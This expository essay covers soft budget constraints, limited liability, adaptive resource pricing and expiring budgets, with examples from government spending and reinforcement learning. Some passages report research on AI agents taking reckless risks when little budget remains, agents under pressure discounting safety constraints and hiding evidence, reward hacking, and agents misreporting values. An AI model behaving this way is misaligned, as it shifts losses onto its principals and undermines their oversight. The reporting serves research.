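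In a simple model, an agent that puts its chance of rescue at p treats a price of λ as (1 − p)λ. At p = 0.75, it treats a price of 1.75 as about 0.44, so it makes the same choices as an agent that splits its costs four ways.

A funder may have good reason to rescue an overspending agent each time and still regret the policy. Suppose a government gives a town £10 million for a bridge worth £12 million. The town spends it all and reports that the half-built bridge needs another £6 million. The government would not have agreed to pay £16 million at the start, but £6 million now buys a bridge worth £12 million, so the government pays. A town that foresees this has little reason to give an honest first estimate.

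*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares this with other cases in which someone can't commit in advance to a decision they will later want to reverse. The charitable fund that couldn't keep to any date for giving had the same problem, except that there it was the agent who couldn't commit, rather than the principal.

Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, measured the effect in Sweden, where the central government made many transfers to local governments. On average, a local government's debt rose by more than 20% when its constraint went from hard to soft. If the effect is the same in reverse, a believable refusal to rescue would cut debt by about a sixth or more. More debt doesn't always mean more waste, since a town may borrow for good purposes. But a town that borrows more because it expects someone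 else to repay has less reason to check whether the purpose is good.

The Netherlands may be an exception. *Soft budget constraint but no moral hazard?* treats the bailouts of Dutch local governments as a puzzle for this theory.

### Running out on purpose

An agent can also force a rescue by spending its money early. In American government, this is a coercive deficiency. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, describes how agencies used up a full year's funds partway through the year and then asked for more. Congress could pay or let government functions stop, and it often paid. (Year-end spending, when an agency rushes to use money it would otherwise lose, is a different problem.)

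Congress responded with the Antideficiency Act, whose first provisions date from 1870. It forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has provided. Agencies could get round this by letting people work without pay. In 1884, the Indian Office had no money to pay its temporary staff, so they sent their claim to Congress. Congress paid it and then generally barred agencies from accepting voluntary services unless the law authorised them. Today an official who breaks the Act can lose their job, and one who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to two years.

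The penalties have been mild. Axios' *ICE's cash crisis deepens amid immigration crackdown* (2025) reports that prosecutors had never charged anyone under the Act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, collects the violations that agencies report. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) lists nine, three of which involved spending more than the available funds. The Army National Guard committed $102 million too much to bonuses over two years after a monitoring system failed, and the official responsible got a verbal warning. The Department of Agriculture committed about $951 million without the required approval and decided that no discipline was warranted. The Department of Labor took seven years to report a violation from 2017.

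Most of these look like mistakes, not attempts to put pressure on Congress. Agencies also chose which cases to report and described them in their own words, so we can't tell from them how much deliberate overspending the Act prevents.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a better test. In June 2025, Axios reported an estimate that ICE was $1 billion over budget with more than three months of the fiscal year left. The administration was demanding 3,000 arrests a day, and ICE's detention centres were far past capacity. Its parent department had asked for at least $2 billion more. One Democratic senator called the overspending illegal, while the department said it was rooting out waste. A Republican senator on the same subcommittee hoped Congress would find the money in time.

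In July, President Trump signed a law that gave ICE $75 billion with few strings attached, as Michigan Public (2026) describes it, and the money has helped shield the agency from pressure by Congress. This doesn't prove that overspending brings in more money, because the funding was already in the bill before the shortfall became urgent, and the bill's backers wanted more arrests anyway. But ICE's managers could reasonably expect a bailout, and the threat of prosecution gave them little reason to slow down.

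The Act restrains the official who spends but leaves Congress free to pay, the weakness Kornai's theory would predict. Since 1980, the government has also read the Act as requiring most of an agency's work to stop when its funding lapses. Congress can therefore refuse to pay, but doing so causes serious disruption, as in the shutdown that began in October 2025 and lasted 42 days. Work that protects life or property can continue during a shutdown. A former budget official told Axios he expected the administration to use an exception of this kind to keep spending.

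### Nothing left to lose

When no rescue is coming, an agent that is nearly out of money may gamble. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev argues that officials in charge of failing state firms keep them running and bet on a recovery, because selling would mean recognising the loss and admitting failure. If the bet fails, the officials are little worse off than if they had admitted failure at the start, and the state bears the extra loss.

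Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, give a precise model of such an agent. At each step t, the agent picks an action and receives a reward R, which may be negative. Rewards and the budget b are in the same units, so a good outcome refills the budget and a bad one drains it:

b_t = b_{t−1} + max(−b_{t−1}, R).

The second term keeps the budget from falling below zero. An agent that holds 10 and suffers a loss of 100 ends with 0, not −90. At zero it must stop and earns nothing more.

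The reward that matters to the agent is therefore the clipped reward, which cuts off any loss larger than the budget:

R̃ = max(−b, R), while b is above zero.

This is limited liability: the agent can't lose more than it holds, so someone else bears the other 90.

The value of holding b at step t is the sum of two terms:

v_t(b) = E[R̃] + Σ P(b′) v_{t+1}(b′), summed over budgets b′ above zero.

The first term is the clipped reward the agent expects from this step. It favours risk, because the agent receives all of a gain but bears only part of a large loss. The second term is what the agent expects to earn later, counting only the cases in which it still has a budget, so it favours survival. The sum has the same form as the test for hoarding, which also adds the gain from acting now to the value of the remaining budget.

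This agent's only objective is to maximize its total reward, with no built-in preference for or against risk. How it treats risk depends on its budget and the time left.

With a large budget, the agent is risk-neutral and picks the action with the highest true expected reward. A budget is always large enough if it covers the worst possible loss at every remaining step, because no run of bad luck can then stop the agent early. The required budget shrinks as fewer steps remain.

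An agent with a small budget and a long time left is cautious. It will accept a lower reward now to improve its chance of surviving, because all its later rewards depend on its survival.

An agent with a small budget and little time left acts recklessly. It has few later rewards to lose, so it picks the action with the highest possible reward and ignores how bad the other outcomes could be.

The agent's caution is prudent saving if the principal also loses everything when the budget runs out. But if the principal could easily top up the budget or restart the agent, survival is worth less than the agent believes, and the principal may see the same caution as hoarding.

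### The assistant's last answer

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget and a neutral one adds 1. A dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the budget reaches zero, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme answer that goes into great depth.

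| Action | Possible outcomes | True expected reward | Clipped, at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | Neutral, always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | Satisfied 90%, dissatisfied 10% | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | Satisfied 95%, very dissatisfied 5% | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the principal, at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant loses 10 whether the user is dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. So the moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the assistant, and the extreme one is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The assistant picks the extreme answer because it goes wrong less often.

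On these figures, the assistant would pick the extreme answer in the last round if its budget were below 50 and the moderate answer if it were above 50. At 50, each answer is worth 7. An assistant with more goodwill expects to gain less from the last round because it has more to lose: it expects to gain 9 with a budget of 10, but only 7.5 with a budget of 40.

### Why a larger penalty fails

Punishing the worst outcome more harshly has no effect once the penalty exceeds what the assistant holds. An assistant that holds 10 loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000.

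Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative. Asking for detail is the only action that leads to a neutral outcome, so the assistant asks if neutral outcomes earn a bonus of more than 8, which makes asking worth more than 9.

This protects the principal from disaster but can leave it worse off on average, since asking is worth 1 and even the extreme answer is worth 4.5. The trade makes sense only if the principal really loses more than 170 when a user is very dissatisfied. That is possible, because the harm may continue after the conversation ends.

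The moderate answer would be better, but the principal in the model can reward only outcomes, not actions. Increasing the reward for satisfying users makes things worse, because the extreme answer satisfies them slightly more often.

The paper proves that a suitable reward exists if two of the available actions have no outcomes in common, as with asking and giving the extreme answer. It argues that if the assistant couldn't ask, the principal would have no way to rule out the worst outcome at low budgets.

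That seems too pessimistic. A penalty can't take away more than the agent has, but the principal can give it more to lose by adding a bonus to every outcome except the worst one. With one round left and a budget of 10, the moderate answer becomes the assistant's best choice once the bonus exceeds 40. Its budget and the bonus then total more than 50, the level at which it stopped gambling without any bonus.

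The bonus costs nothing if it is only a number in a computer program, but an employer who used the same method on staff would have to pay it nearly every time. The principal also has to know roughly what the agent's budget is. If every action might lead to the worst outcome, no reward can rule it out.

### A longer horizon

With more rounds, the assistant also risks losing the rest of the conversation. At a budget of 10, an assistant that asks for detail gives up 8 in this round to avoid a 5% chance that the user leaves. This is worthwhile only if the rest of the conversation is worth at least 160, or about 23 rounds at 7 a round.

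In fact it takes many more, because a question raises the budget only to 11, while a successful answer raises it to 20. In the paper's calculations, the agent stops picking the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds.

As a rough rule, the number of extra rounds needed before the agent avoids the risky action is proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the difference in survival chances between the safe and risky actions. If the risky action is only slightly more dangerous, the horizon has to be much longer.

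This matters when an agent plans over a shorter period than its principal cares about, perhaps because longer plans take more computation. But a longer horizon can make the agent too cautious instead of reckless. An assistant with little goodwill and hundreds of rounds left may keep asking questions, each worth 1 to the principal, when a moderate answer would be worth 7.

### Calculations and coin flips

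Jarne Ornia and colleagues checked the theory on three problems. They computed the best policy for each by working backwards from the last step, without training any agents. They then compared that policy's value with what an agent would earn if it never had to stop and always took the action with the highest true expected reward.

In the assistant problem, an agent with a small budget and little time did better than that benchmark because it didn't have to bear its worst losses. With more time, it did worse than the benchmark because it had to act cautiously. The gap shrank towards zero as the budget grew. The pattern was very similar in a random problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20.

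In the third problem, the agent can flip a silver coin that always pays $1, or a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chance. Silver pays more on average and carries no risk, so an agent that had to cover its losses would have no reason to choose gold.

When the agent has $1 and three rounds to play, however, its expected final wealth is $6.88 if it starts with gold and $6.50 if it starts with silver. A principal who had to cover the agent's debts would prefer three silver flips, which would leave $4 for certain, to the agent's best policy, which would leave the principal with an expected $1.25.

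The model leaves out much of what real agents face. It has a single resource, survival means only staying above a budget threshold, and the agent knows all the odds and always finds the best policy. The paper lists these limits and also warns that changing the rewards may have side effects, such as an agent that learns to collect the reward without doing what the principal wanted.

### Language models with little left

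In an appendix, five language models played the coin game. Three of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, can reason at length before they answer. With $1, three rounds and permission to think as long as they needed, all three chose gold, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. The three reasoning models also chose silver when told to answer quickly. With ten rounds, all five chose silver, which is the right choice for that game.

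This fits the prediction that an agent has to reason well to exploit limited liability. But the authors say they didn't aim for statistically significant results. The instructions also told each model to maximize its expected returns and explained that play would stop if the money ran out. A model that chose gold was solving the problem correctly as stated, so its choice isn't evidence that it prefers risk. Some of the right answers also came from faulty reasoning. In its working for the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a loss on the last flip as the full $10, even when it would have had less than $10 left.

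Other researchers report that scarcity and threats can lead language models to break rules as well as take risks. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that as resources and options dwindle, agents may start to discount safety constraints to keep making progress on a task. The paper attributes this to the agent's interaction with its surroundings rather than to a psychological state such as fear. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that faced dismissal if its company kept losing money, and finds that models under such pressure may act riskily and hide the evidence.

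Models differ, though. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they could run out of energy and die. The threat of death changed how reliably some models carried out their tasks, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

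## Charging the agent a price for each unit it uses

An agent that bears only part of the cost of a resource uses too much of it, so one remedy is to charge the agent the full price of every unit. That price is hard to set when future tasks are unknown. One common method is to start with a guess and correct it as the agent uses the resource.

### Turning a limit into a price

Suppose an agent wants the most value V it can get from a budget of B units. The Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge. If U is the number of units used, the agent maximises

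L = V − λ(U − B).

Each unit over budget lowers the agent's payoff by λ, and each unit left over raises it by λ. The term λB is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect any choice, and the agent still accepts a task when v > λc.

But λB lets the designer check how close a plan is to the best one within budget. A plan that stays within budget has U ≤ B, so its L is at least as large as its V. The highest L at a given price is therefore an upper limit on the value of every plan within budget, and the best price is the one that makes this limit lowest. In the five-task example, a price of 1.5 gives a limit of 23.5, so the plan worth 22 is at most 1.5 below the best in value.

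### Correcting the price as the agent spends

To find the price during the work, the designer needs a spending plan. If the plan is to use ρ units a day and the agent uses c, the next day's price is

λ(next) = max(0, λ + η(c − ρ)).

The price goes up when spending runs ahead of the plan and down when it lags. The step size η controls how quickly.

Suppose an agent has 50 units for ten days, so ρ is 5. The price starts at 1 and η is 0.1.

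| Day | Price | Task's value | Units needed | Charge | Decision | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | Accept | 1 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 9 | 8 | 10.4 | Decline | 1.3 + 0.1 × (0 − 5) = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | Accept | 0.8 + 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 0.9 |

After three days the agent has used 14 units against a planned 15, so the price is 0.1 below where it started. Unless the price hits zero, it equals the starting price plus η times the difference between the agent's total actual and planned use so far.

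The agent also made a mistake by refusing a task worth 9 for 8 units on day 2, then accepting one worth 6 for 6 units, a worse rate, on day 3. The price had moved too far in response to a single day. With η at 0.02, the price would have been 1.06 on day 2 and 1.12 on day 3, so the agent would have accepted the better task, declined the worse one, and earned 21 instead of 18, using 16 units.

### What the rule guarantees

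The guarantees depend on how much the agent knows when it chooses. The easiest case is when it sees each task's value and cost before deciding, as a hotel does when someone asks for a room. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse a family of rules that includes the one above. They measure the agent's loss relative to a planner who knows every request in advance. If the requests are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the budget grows in proportion to their number, the expected loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of requests. With four times as many requests, the bound on total loss roughly doubles, so the bound on loss per request halves. No algorithm can improve on that rate without stronger assumptions.

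Balseiro and colleagues get a similar rate when demand is seasonal. If an adversary picks the requests, the agent is guaranteed only a fixed fraction of the planner's total, and that fraction depends on how scarce the resource is. The rule doesn't exhaust the budget too early, whatever the requests are.

Online advertisers use such rules to pace their budgets. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser who can keep unspent money should treat each pound spent as costing 1 + λ, the pound itself plus the value λ of the budget it uses up. The right bid is the ad's value divided by 1 + λ. If λ is 0.5, an advertiser should bid £2 for an ad worth £3. If the best rival bid is £1.80, the advertiser wins at a full cost of £2.70. If the best rival bid is £2.20, the advertiser is better off losing, because the full cost of winning would be £3.30,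 more than the ad is worth.

*Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample* (2023) credits a 2019 paper by Balseiro and Gur with the worst-case guarantee for these auctions. In the long run, the advertiser gets at least a fixed share of the best possible total. That share is the budget per auction divided by the highest value an ad can have, so with £1 per auction and ads worth up to £10, it is a tenth. The 2023 paper also describes a version of the rule that accepts any spending plan, so a toy shop can plan to spend more in December.

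The problem is harder when the agent must try an action to learn how much it earns and what resources it uses. Computer scientists call this "bandits with knapsacks", after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and the limited space in a bag. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) shows that repeating the best single action can be a poor standard for judging the agent. Suppose one action uses a unit of fuel, another uses an hour of staff time, and each earns 1. With 100 units of fuel and 100 hours, either action alone earns 100, but alternating between them earns 200.

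One of their algorithms keeps a price for each resource. It assumes the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost for each action, then picks the most cost-effective one. This optimism gives the agent a reason to try actions it knows little about. Let m be the number of actions, B the smallest budget and OPT the best expected total. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm's loss is at most

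√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B).

With four actions, the second term alone is a fifth of the best total when the smallest budget is 100, and a fiftieth when it is 10,000. Experiments use up the budget, so an agent with a small budget can't learn much before it has to stop. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They assume that the distribution of each action's rewards and costs stays the same over time, so their guarantee doesn't cover a supplier who doubles his prices halfway through.

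In a constrained decision process, each action also changes the situation the agent faces next. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent following the price rule meets its limits in the long run with probability one. If use never differs from the plan by more than D units in a step, the agent's average reward falls short of the best by at most ηD²/2. For example, if daily use is between 0 and 10 and the plan is 5, the shortfall is at most 1.25 a day for η = 0.1 and 0.25 a day for η = 0.02.

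This guarantee holds only if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) stays below every limit with room to spare. The use the agent measures in each period must be an unbiased estimate of its policy's long-run average. The agent must also follow the best policy for the current price, which is a demanding requirement because most of the effort goes into learning such policies. The limit applies only to the long-run average, so the agent can still far exceed it in any given week.

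### When no price works

Suppose an agent has 10 units and two tasks, each requiring 6 units and worth 12. At any price below 2 per unit, the agent accepts both tasks, which require 2 more units than it has. At any price above 2, it rejects both and leaves all 10 units idle. At exactly 2, the charge for each task equals its value, so the agent is indifferent. The best it can do with 10 units is complete one task, but no price gives it a reason to choose exactly one.

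Correcting the price every day doesn't solve this. If the same two tasks come up each day, the price hovers around 2, and the agent does both tasks on about five days in six and neither on the rest. On average it uses 10 units a day and earns 20. The randomising described by Brooks and Geoffrion gives the same average, but neither method helps if 10 units is a hard limit for the day, such as all the fuel in a tank.

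A hard cap deals with the full-tank case. If the price is 1 and the agent is forbidden any task it can't cover, it accepts one task, has 4 units left and must turn down the other, which is the best possible outcome. Without a price, the cap is the same as the greedy rule. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) combines such a cap with an adjustable price. Its algorithm does nothing whenever less than one unit of any resource remains, so it can never use more than it has. This leaves a little of the resource unused, which matters only when the budget is small.

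Another option, used in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), is to add a running total of the agent's resource use to what it observes and penalise every run that exceeds the limit. In the two-task example, a penalty of more than 12 for going over 10 units would make the agent do one task and stop. The penalty works only if the agent can bear it, which is the difficulty that limited liability raised in the last section.

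### Why a single reward may not be enough

The two-task problem arises because tasks can't be divided. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which prices fail even though the agent can divide its time as finely as it likes.

Suppose a robot moves between a hall and two rooms. From the hall it must enter one of the rooms, and from a room it can stay or go back to the hall. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room, and as much of the remaining time as possible in the hall. A designer might give it 1 point for each step in the hall and some number of points for each step in each room.

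If both rooms are worth less than 1 point, the robot returns to the hall whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the rooms. If one room is worth more than 1 point and more than the other room, the robot stays in it forever. If both are worth exactly 1 point, every policy earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Yet there is a simple policy that works well, in which the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between its two options and ends up spending a third of its time in each place.

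So some problems with limits have no equivalent single reward, at least if that reward must be a fixed weighted sum of the original ones. The designer can still solve them by letting the weights, which act as prices, change. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train the robot to respond to any set of prices, then keep correcting the prices while it works. In their run, the robot switched between policies that were each wrong, but on average it spent exactly a third of its time in the room they tracked.

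A designer who stops correcting the price after training may therefore end up with one of the wrong policies. Averaging all the policies would also work in principle, but this is hard when each one is a large set of learned parameters.

The method also worked in a larger test, in which an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The agent met every requirement over 200,000 steps in all 100 runs. These were simulations, and the agent first trained for a million iterations.

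### Getting the price wrong

An agent does nothing if the price is too high, and an adjustable price takes time to come down. Suppose the earlier agent, with 50 units for ten days, is offered the first day's task, worth 12 for 8 units, every day. If the price starts at 4 instead of 1, the agent does nothing for six days while the price falls by 0.5 a day. It then does three tasks in the last four days, though its budget would have covered six. With the smaller step of 0.02, which led to better choices earlier, the price would fall by only 0.1 a day and the agent would stay idle for all ten days.

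A large step corrects a bad guess faster but makes the price swing more. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the system learns the price and warns that it can oscillate, partly because an agent needs time to learn how to behave at a new price. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had their robot learn and adjust prices together, one price crossed the critical level around training run 382,000 and kept rising, but the robot's behaviour didn't change until about run 390,000.

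Engineers have long dealt with similar delays in thermostats and cruise control. The basic rule responds to the total overspend so far. A method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, described in the textbook, also responds to how large the overspend is now and how fast it is changing, so the price can start to fall before the agent is back on plan. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating the disturbances that push spending off plan, so the price can compensate for them. It reports less oscillation than the earlier methods, though only in simulated environments.

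A designer who prefers a fixed price can test several. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight prices, from 0.3 to 1,000, for breaking safety limits. It set a maximum price by requiring the agent to keep more than 75% of the return it earned with no charge. Among the prices that didn't clearly reduce the return, it chose the one with the fewest violations. The chosen price was 0.3 in one environment and 1 in another, so the right price may depend on the task.

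Too low a price leads to waste, even in some cases where users together cover the whole cost. In *Incentives-Based Mechanism for Efficient Demand Response Programs* (Barreto, Mojica-Nava and Quijano, 2014), electricity users all pay the average cost of a unit. When one user's extra demand raises that average, everyone pays more, but that user considers only the increase in their own bill.

Suppose the average cost per unit, in pounds, equals the total number of units used, and every unit is worth £12 to whoever uses it. The users' combined gain is greatest at 6 units. Two users who each maximize their own gain use 8 units in total, four use 9.6, and a very large number use almost 12. Barreto and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions, that total demand is never more than twice the efficient level. They propose payments that would reduce demand to that level, but these may require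 an outside subsidy.

### Agents that see the adjustment coming

An agent that pays the price and knows how it adjusts can profit by holding back. Suppose the price is 1, the plan is 5 units a day and η is 0.1. Today's task is worth 9 and tomorrow's is worth 12, and each needs 8 units. If the agent does both, it gains 1 today, the price rises to 1.3, and it gains 1.6 tomorrow, for a total of 2.6. If it skips today's task, the price falls to 0.5 and it gains 8 tomorrow. The charge therefore gives the agent a reason to hoard, and the principal loses a task that was worth its cost.

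*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies this problem when several agents compete for a resource and only they know what it is worth to them. In each round, the agents report their values and the planner gives the resource to the agent with the highest reported value minus the charge. In a simulated game of 1,000 rounds, agents that learned from experience exaggerated their values under the standard rule, and the resource often went to the wrong agent.

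The remedy has three parts. The winner pays the per-unit price for what it uses plus the highest net value that any rival reported, so lying can't bring an immediate gain. The planner updates the per-unit price only at the end of each period, so an agent has to keep lying for longer to move it. About once per period, the planner also picks an agent and a sale price at random and sells if the agent's reported value is at least that price. An agent that exaggerates may then have to pay more than the resource is worth to it, and one that understates may miss a chance to buy it for less than it is worth.

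Frozen prices are slower to correct, but Dai and colleagues recover most of the lost speed by predicting what agents will use at each price. They prove that an equilibrium exists in which agents are nearly honest, no limit is ever broken, and the loss grows at close to the lowest rate possible even if every agent were honest. They don't prove that real agents would reach that equilibrium. The proof also assumes that agents care less about later gains than immediate ones. A patient agent could gain by lying for a whole period to get lower prices afterwards, and many agents a principal would want to employ are patient.

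### When a charge replaces a moral motive

A charge gives the agent another reason to use less, but it can also weaken the agent's moral reasons for doing so. Suppose an office worker would feel guilty about printing 200 pages for a hobby. If the office starts charging 2p a page, the worker may decide that paying £4 makes the printing acceptable and go ahead.

Hwang and Bowles (2014), in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, distinguish two forms of this effect, which economists call crowding out. In categorical crowding out, the mere presence of an incentive weakens the moral motive by a fixed amount. In marginal crowding out, the loss grows with the size of the incentive. Their model concerns subsidies for contributing to a public good, but they note that it applies equally to a tax on contributing too little. Applied to a charge of s per unit of resource, it makes the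 agent's full price per unit

s + M(1 − k − js).

Here M is the moral cost the agent would feel without a charge, k is the share that any charge removes, and j is the further share that each unit of charge removes.

Suppose the moral cost M is 4 and the principal wants the agent to act on a full price of 6. Without crowding out, a charge of 2 is enough. If any charge removes half the moral cost, a charge of 2 leaves the full price at 2 + 2 = 4, the same as with no charge, and the principal needs a charge of 4. If each unit of charge removes a tenth of the original moral cost, the principal needs a charge of about 3.3. If each unit removes a quarter, the moral cost falls as fast as the charge rises, so the charge has no effect until it exceeds 4 and the moral cost is gone.

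In the first two cases, crowding out calls for larger incentives, though people often take it as a reason to use smaller ones. Hwang and Bowles explain why larger incentives can be right even when they are expensive to run. Crowding out leaves people contributing less than the planner wants. If the first contributions do the most good, a bigger shortfall makes each extra contribution more valuable, and so worth a bigger incentive. Marginal crowding out also makes each extra pound of incentive less effective, which favours smaller incentives. Categorical crowding out lacks this second effect, so it favours larger incentives in a wider range of cases.

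In one numerical illustration, the best subsidy rises as categorical crowding out gets stronger, until any subsidy would remove about 57% of the moral motive. Beyond that point, the best subsidy is zero. The case for larger incentives is also weaker if the planner has another tool that doesn't cause crowding out, such as publicity about people's duty to contribute.

In a 2008 experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, people could contribute to a shared fund. Without a bonus, someone who cared only about money would have contributed 25 units, but the average was 37. A small bonus for the highest contributor made no significant difference. A large bonus raised the average to 53, when pure self-interest would predict 50. Contributions beyond self-interest therefore fell from 12 units to 3, so the large bonus raised the total mostly by replacing generosity with self-interest.

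From these results, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the extra giving, and that crowding out cut the effect of each further unit of bonus by 26%. The exact percentages are uncertain because they had only two bonus sizes and assumed a straight line between them. In a separate experiment, Heyman and Ariely found that people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate payment.

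### The day-care fine

The best-known example of a charge that backfired comes from a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They followed ten day-care centres in Israel for 20 weeks and recorded how many parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Lateness at the six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

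A common reading is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. This looks like categorical crowding out combined with a fine too small to make up for it. But parents may also have inferred from the 10-shekel fine that the worst consequence of lateness was mild. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would turn their child away. The study can't separate the two explanations, and ten centres are a small sample. It also didn't test a large fine, so it doesn't show that charging for lateness can't work.

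Parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fine, which is harder to reconcile with Hwang and Bowles's model. The model treats crowding out as a temporary response to the situation people are in, so removing the charge should restore the moral motive. The fine may instead have changed parents' preferences for good, a possibility Hwang and Bowles recognise but leave to other work. Parents may also have learned that being late cost little. Under either explanation, a principal can't count on undoing the damage from a small charge by withdrawing it.

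## Budgets that expire, carry over or lose value

Organisations often give their staff a yearly budget and take back whatever is left, while few charge for each unit of a resource. Although an agent that can't keep its money may as well use it, an expiring budget can still lead it to hoard for most of the year and then waste what is left at the end.

### One budget, two failures

Suppose an agency has 100 units to spend over the year, and each unit costs taxpayers 1. Each half-year is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and the agency can't tell in advance which the second half will be. If it spends x units in a half-year, the last unit brings a benefit of 75/x in a busy half and 25/x in a quiet one.

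The agency does best if it spends in the first half until another unit would do only as much good as it is expected to do in the second half.

| First half | Second half | Spent in first half | Spent in second half | Benefit of last unit, first half | Benefit of last unit, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | 33 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Quiet | Busy | 33 | 67 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Busy | Quiet | 60 | 40 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
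| Busy | Busy | 60 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.88 |

On average the agency spends 47 units in the first half and 53 in the second. In a year that stays quiet, it buys things worth 0.38 per unit because unspent money would be worthless to it. In a busy first half, it turns down projects worth nearly 1.25 per unit because it may need the money even more later.

Given the deadline, this early reserve is prudent saving, not hoarding, because the agency can't do better. The problem is the rule, which stops the agency from drawing on money left over from last year. With that money, it could fund more of those good projects and still have a reserve.

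### The last week of September

The example simplifies a model from Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), which tests the model on purchases by the US federal government. The government's financial year ends on 30 September, and most agencies must commit their discretionary money by then or return it to the Treasury.

Liebman and Mahoney used records of 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The last week accounted for 28.6% of spending on the construction of buildings and other structures, but only 0.7% of spending on fuel. This is partly because the law lets agencies use a year's money only for that year's genuine needs. They can't order next year's petrol in September, but a leaking roof they have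 put off repairing until then is still a current need.

One procurement officer on the West Coast said he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East. The caller wanted to know whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. His account fits the contract records, in which the Pacific time zone's share of contracts under $100,000 was unusually high on the last day of the fiscal year.

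A year-end rush isn't necessarily wasteful, because an agency can plan ahead for money it may have left. Liebman and Mahoney measured quality using 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion in total. Each project had a score from 0 to 10 that combined its cost, its punctuality and a judgement by the agency's chief information officer. The odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times higher for spending on projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year, depending on which other differences the analysis controlled for. In a simpler analysis, last-week projects scored one point lower.

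A few large failures account for much of this. Projects in the lowest band of scores received 25.8% of the money committed in the last week of the year, compared with 3.0% in the rest of the year. By number, they made up 8.5% and 2.9% of projects. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) mistakenly reports the spending shares as shares of projects. The difference in scores also comes entirely from the information officers' judgements, since year-end projects did no worse on cost or punctuality. Liebman and Mahoney defend the judgements by arguing that managers can reset a project's milestones after missing them, which inflates the cost and punctuality scores.

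Comparing projects from the same contracting office gave a drop of similar size, though the estimate was less precise. This suggests that the drop isn't simply due to careless staff leaving their contracts until last. Haste may still be part of the cause, because the share of competitive contract spending that went to contracts with only one bidder rose by 1.7 percentage points at the year's end, from about 20%.

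### An agency that could keep its money

Since 1992, the Department of Justice has been able to move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and related projects, where it stays available for up to five years. This allows a rare comparison with budgets that expire.

| | Share of IT spending in last week | Share of other spending in last week |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
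| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department rushed its other purchases at the end of the year about as much as other agencies did, but it didn't rush its IT purchases. Liebman and Mahoney compare the department's IT spending with its other purchases and with spending at other agencies, and estimate that carry-over cut the share of IT spending in the last week by 9.5 percentage points. This is also evidence against the idea that agencies just work through a fixed list of purchases from best to worst, because if they did, carry-over wouldn't change when they spend.

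There is much less evidence on quality. The department's IT projects showed no drop in quality in the last week, but only one of the 15 began that week. It scored the highest, which is encouraging but proves very little. The effect on timing deserves far more confidence because it rests on thousands of contracts.

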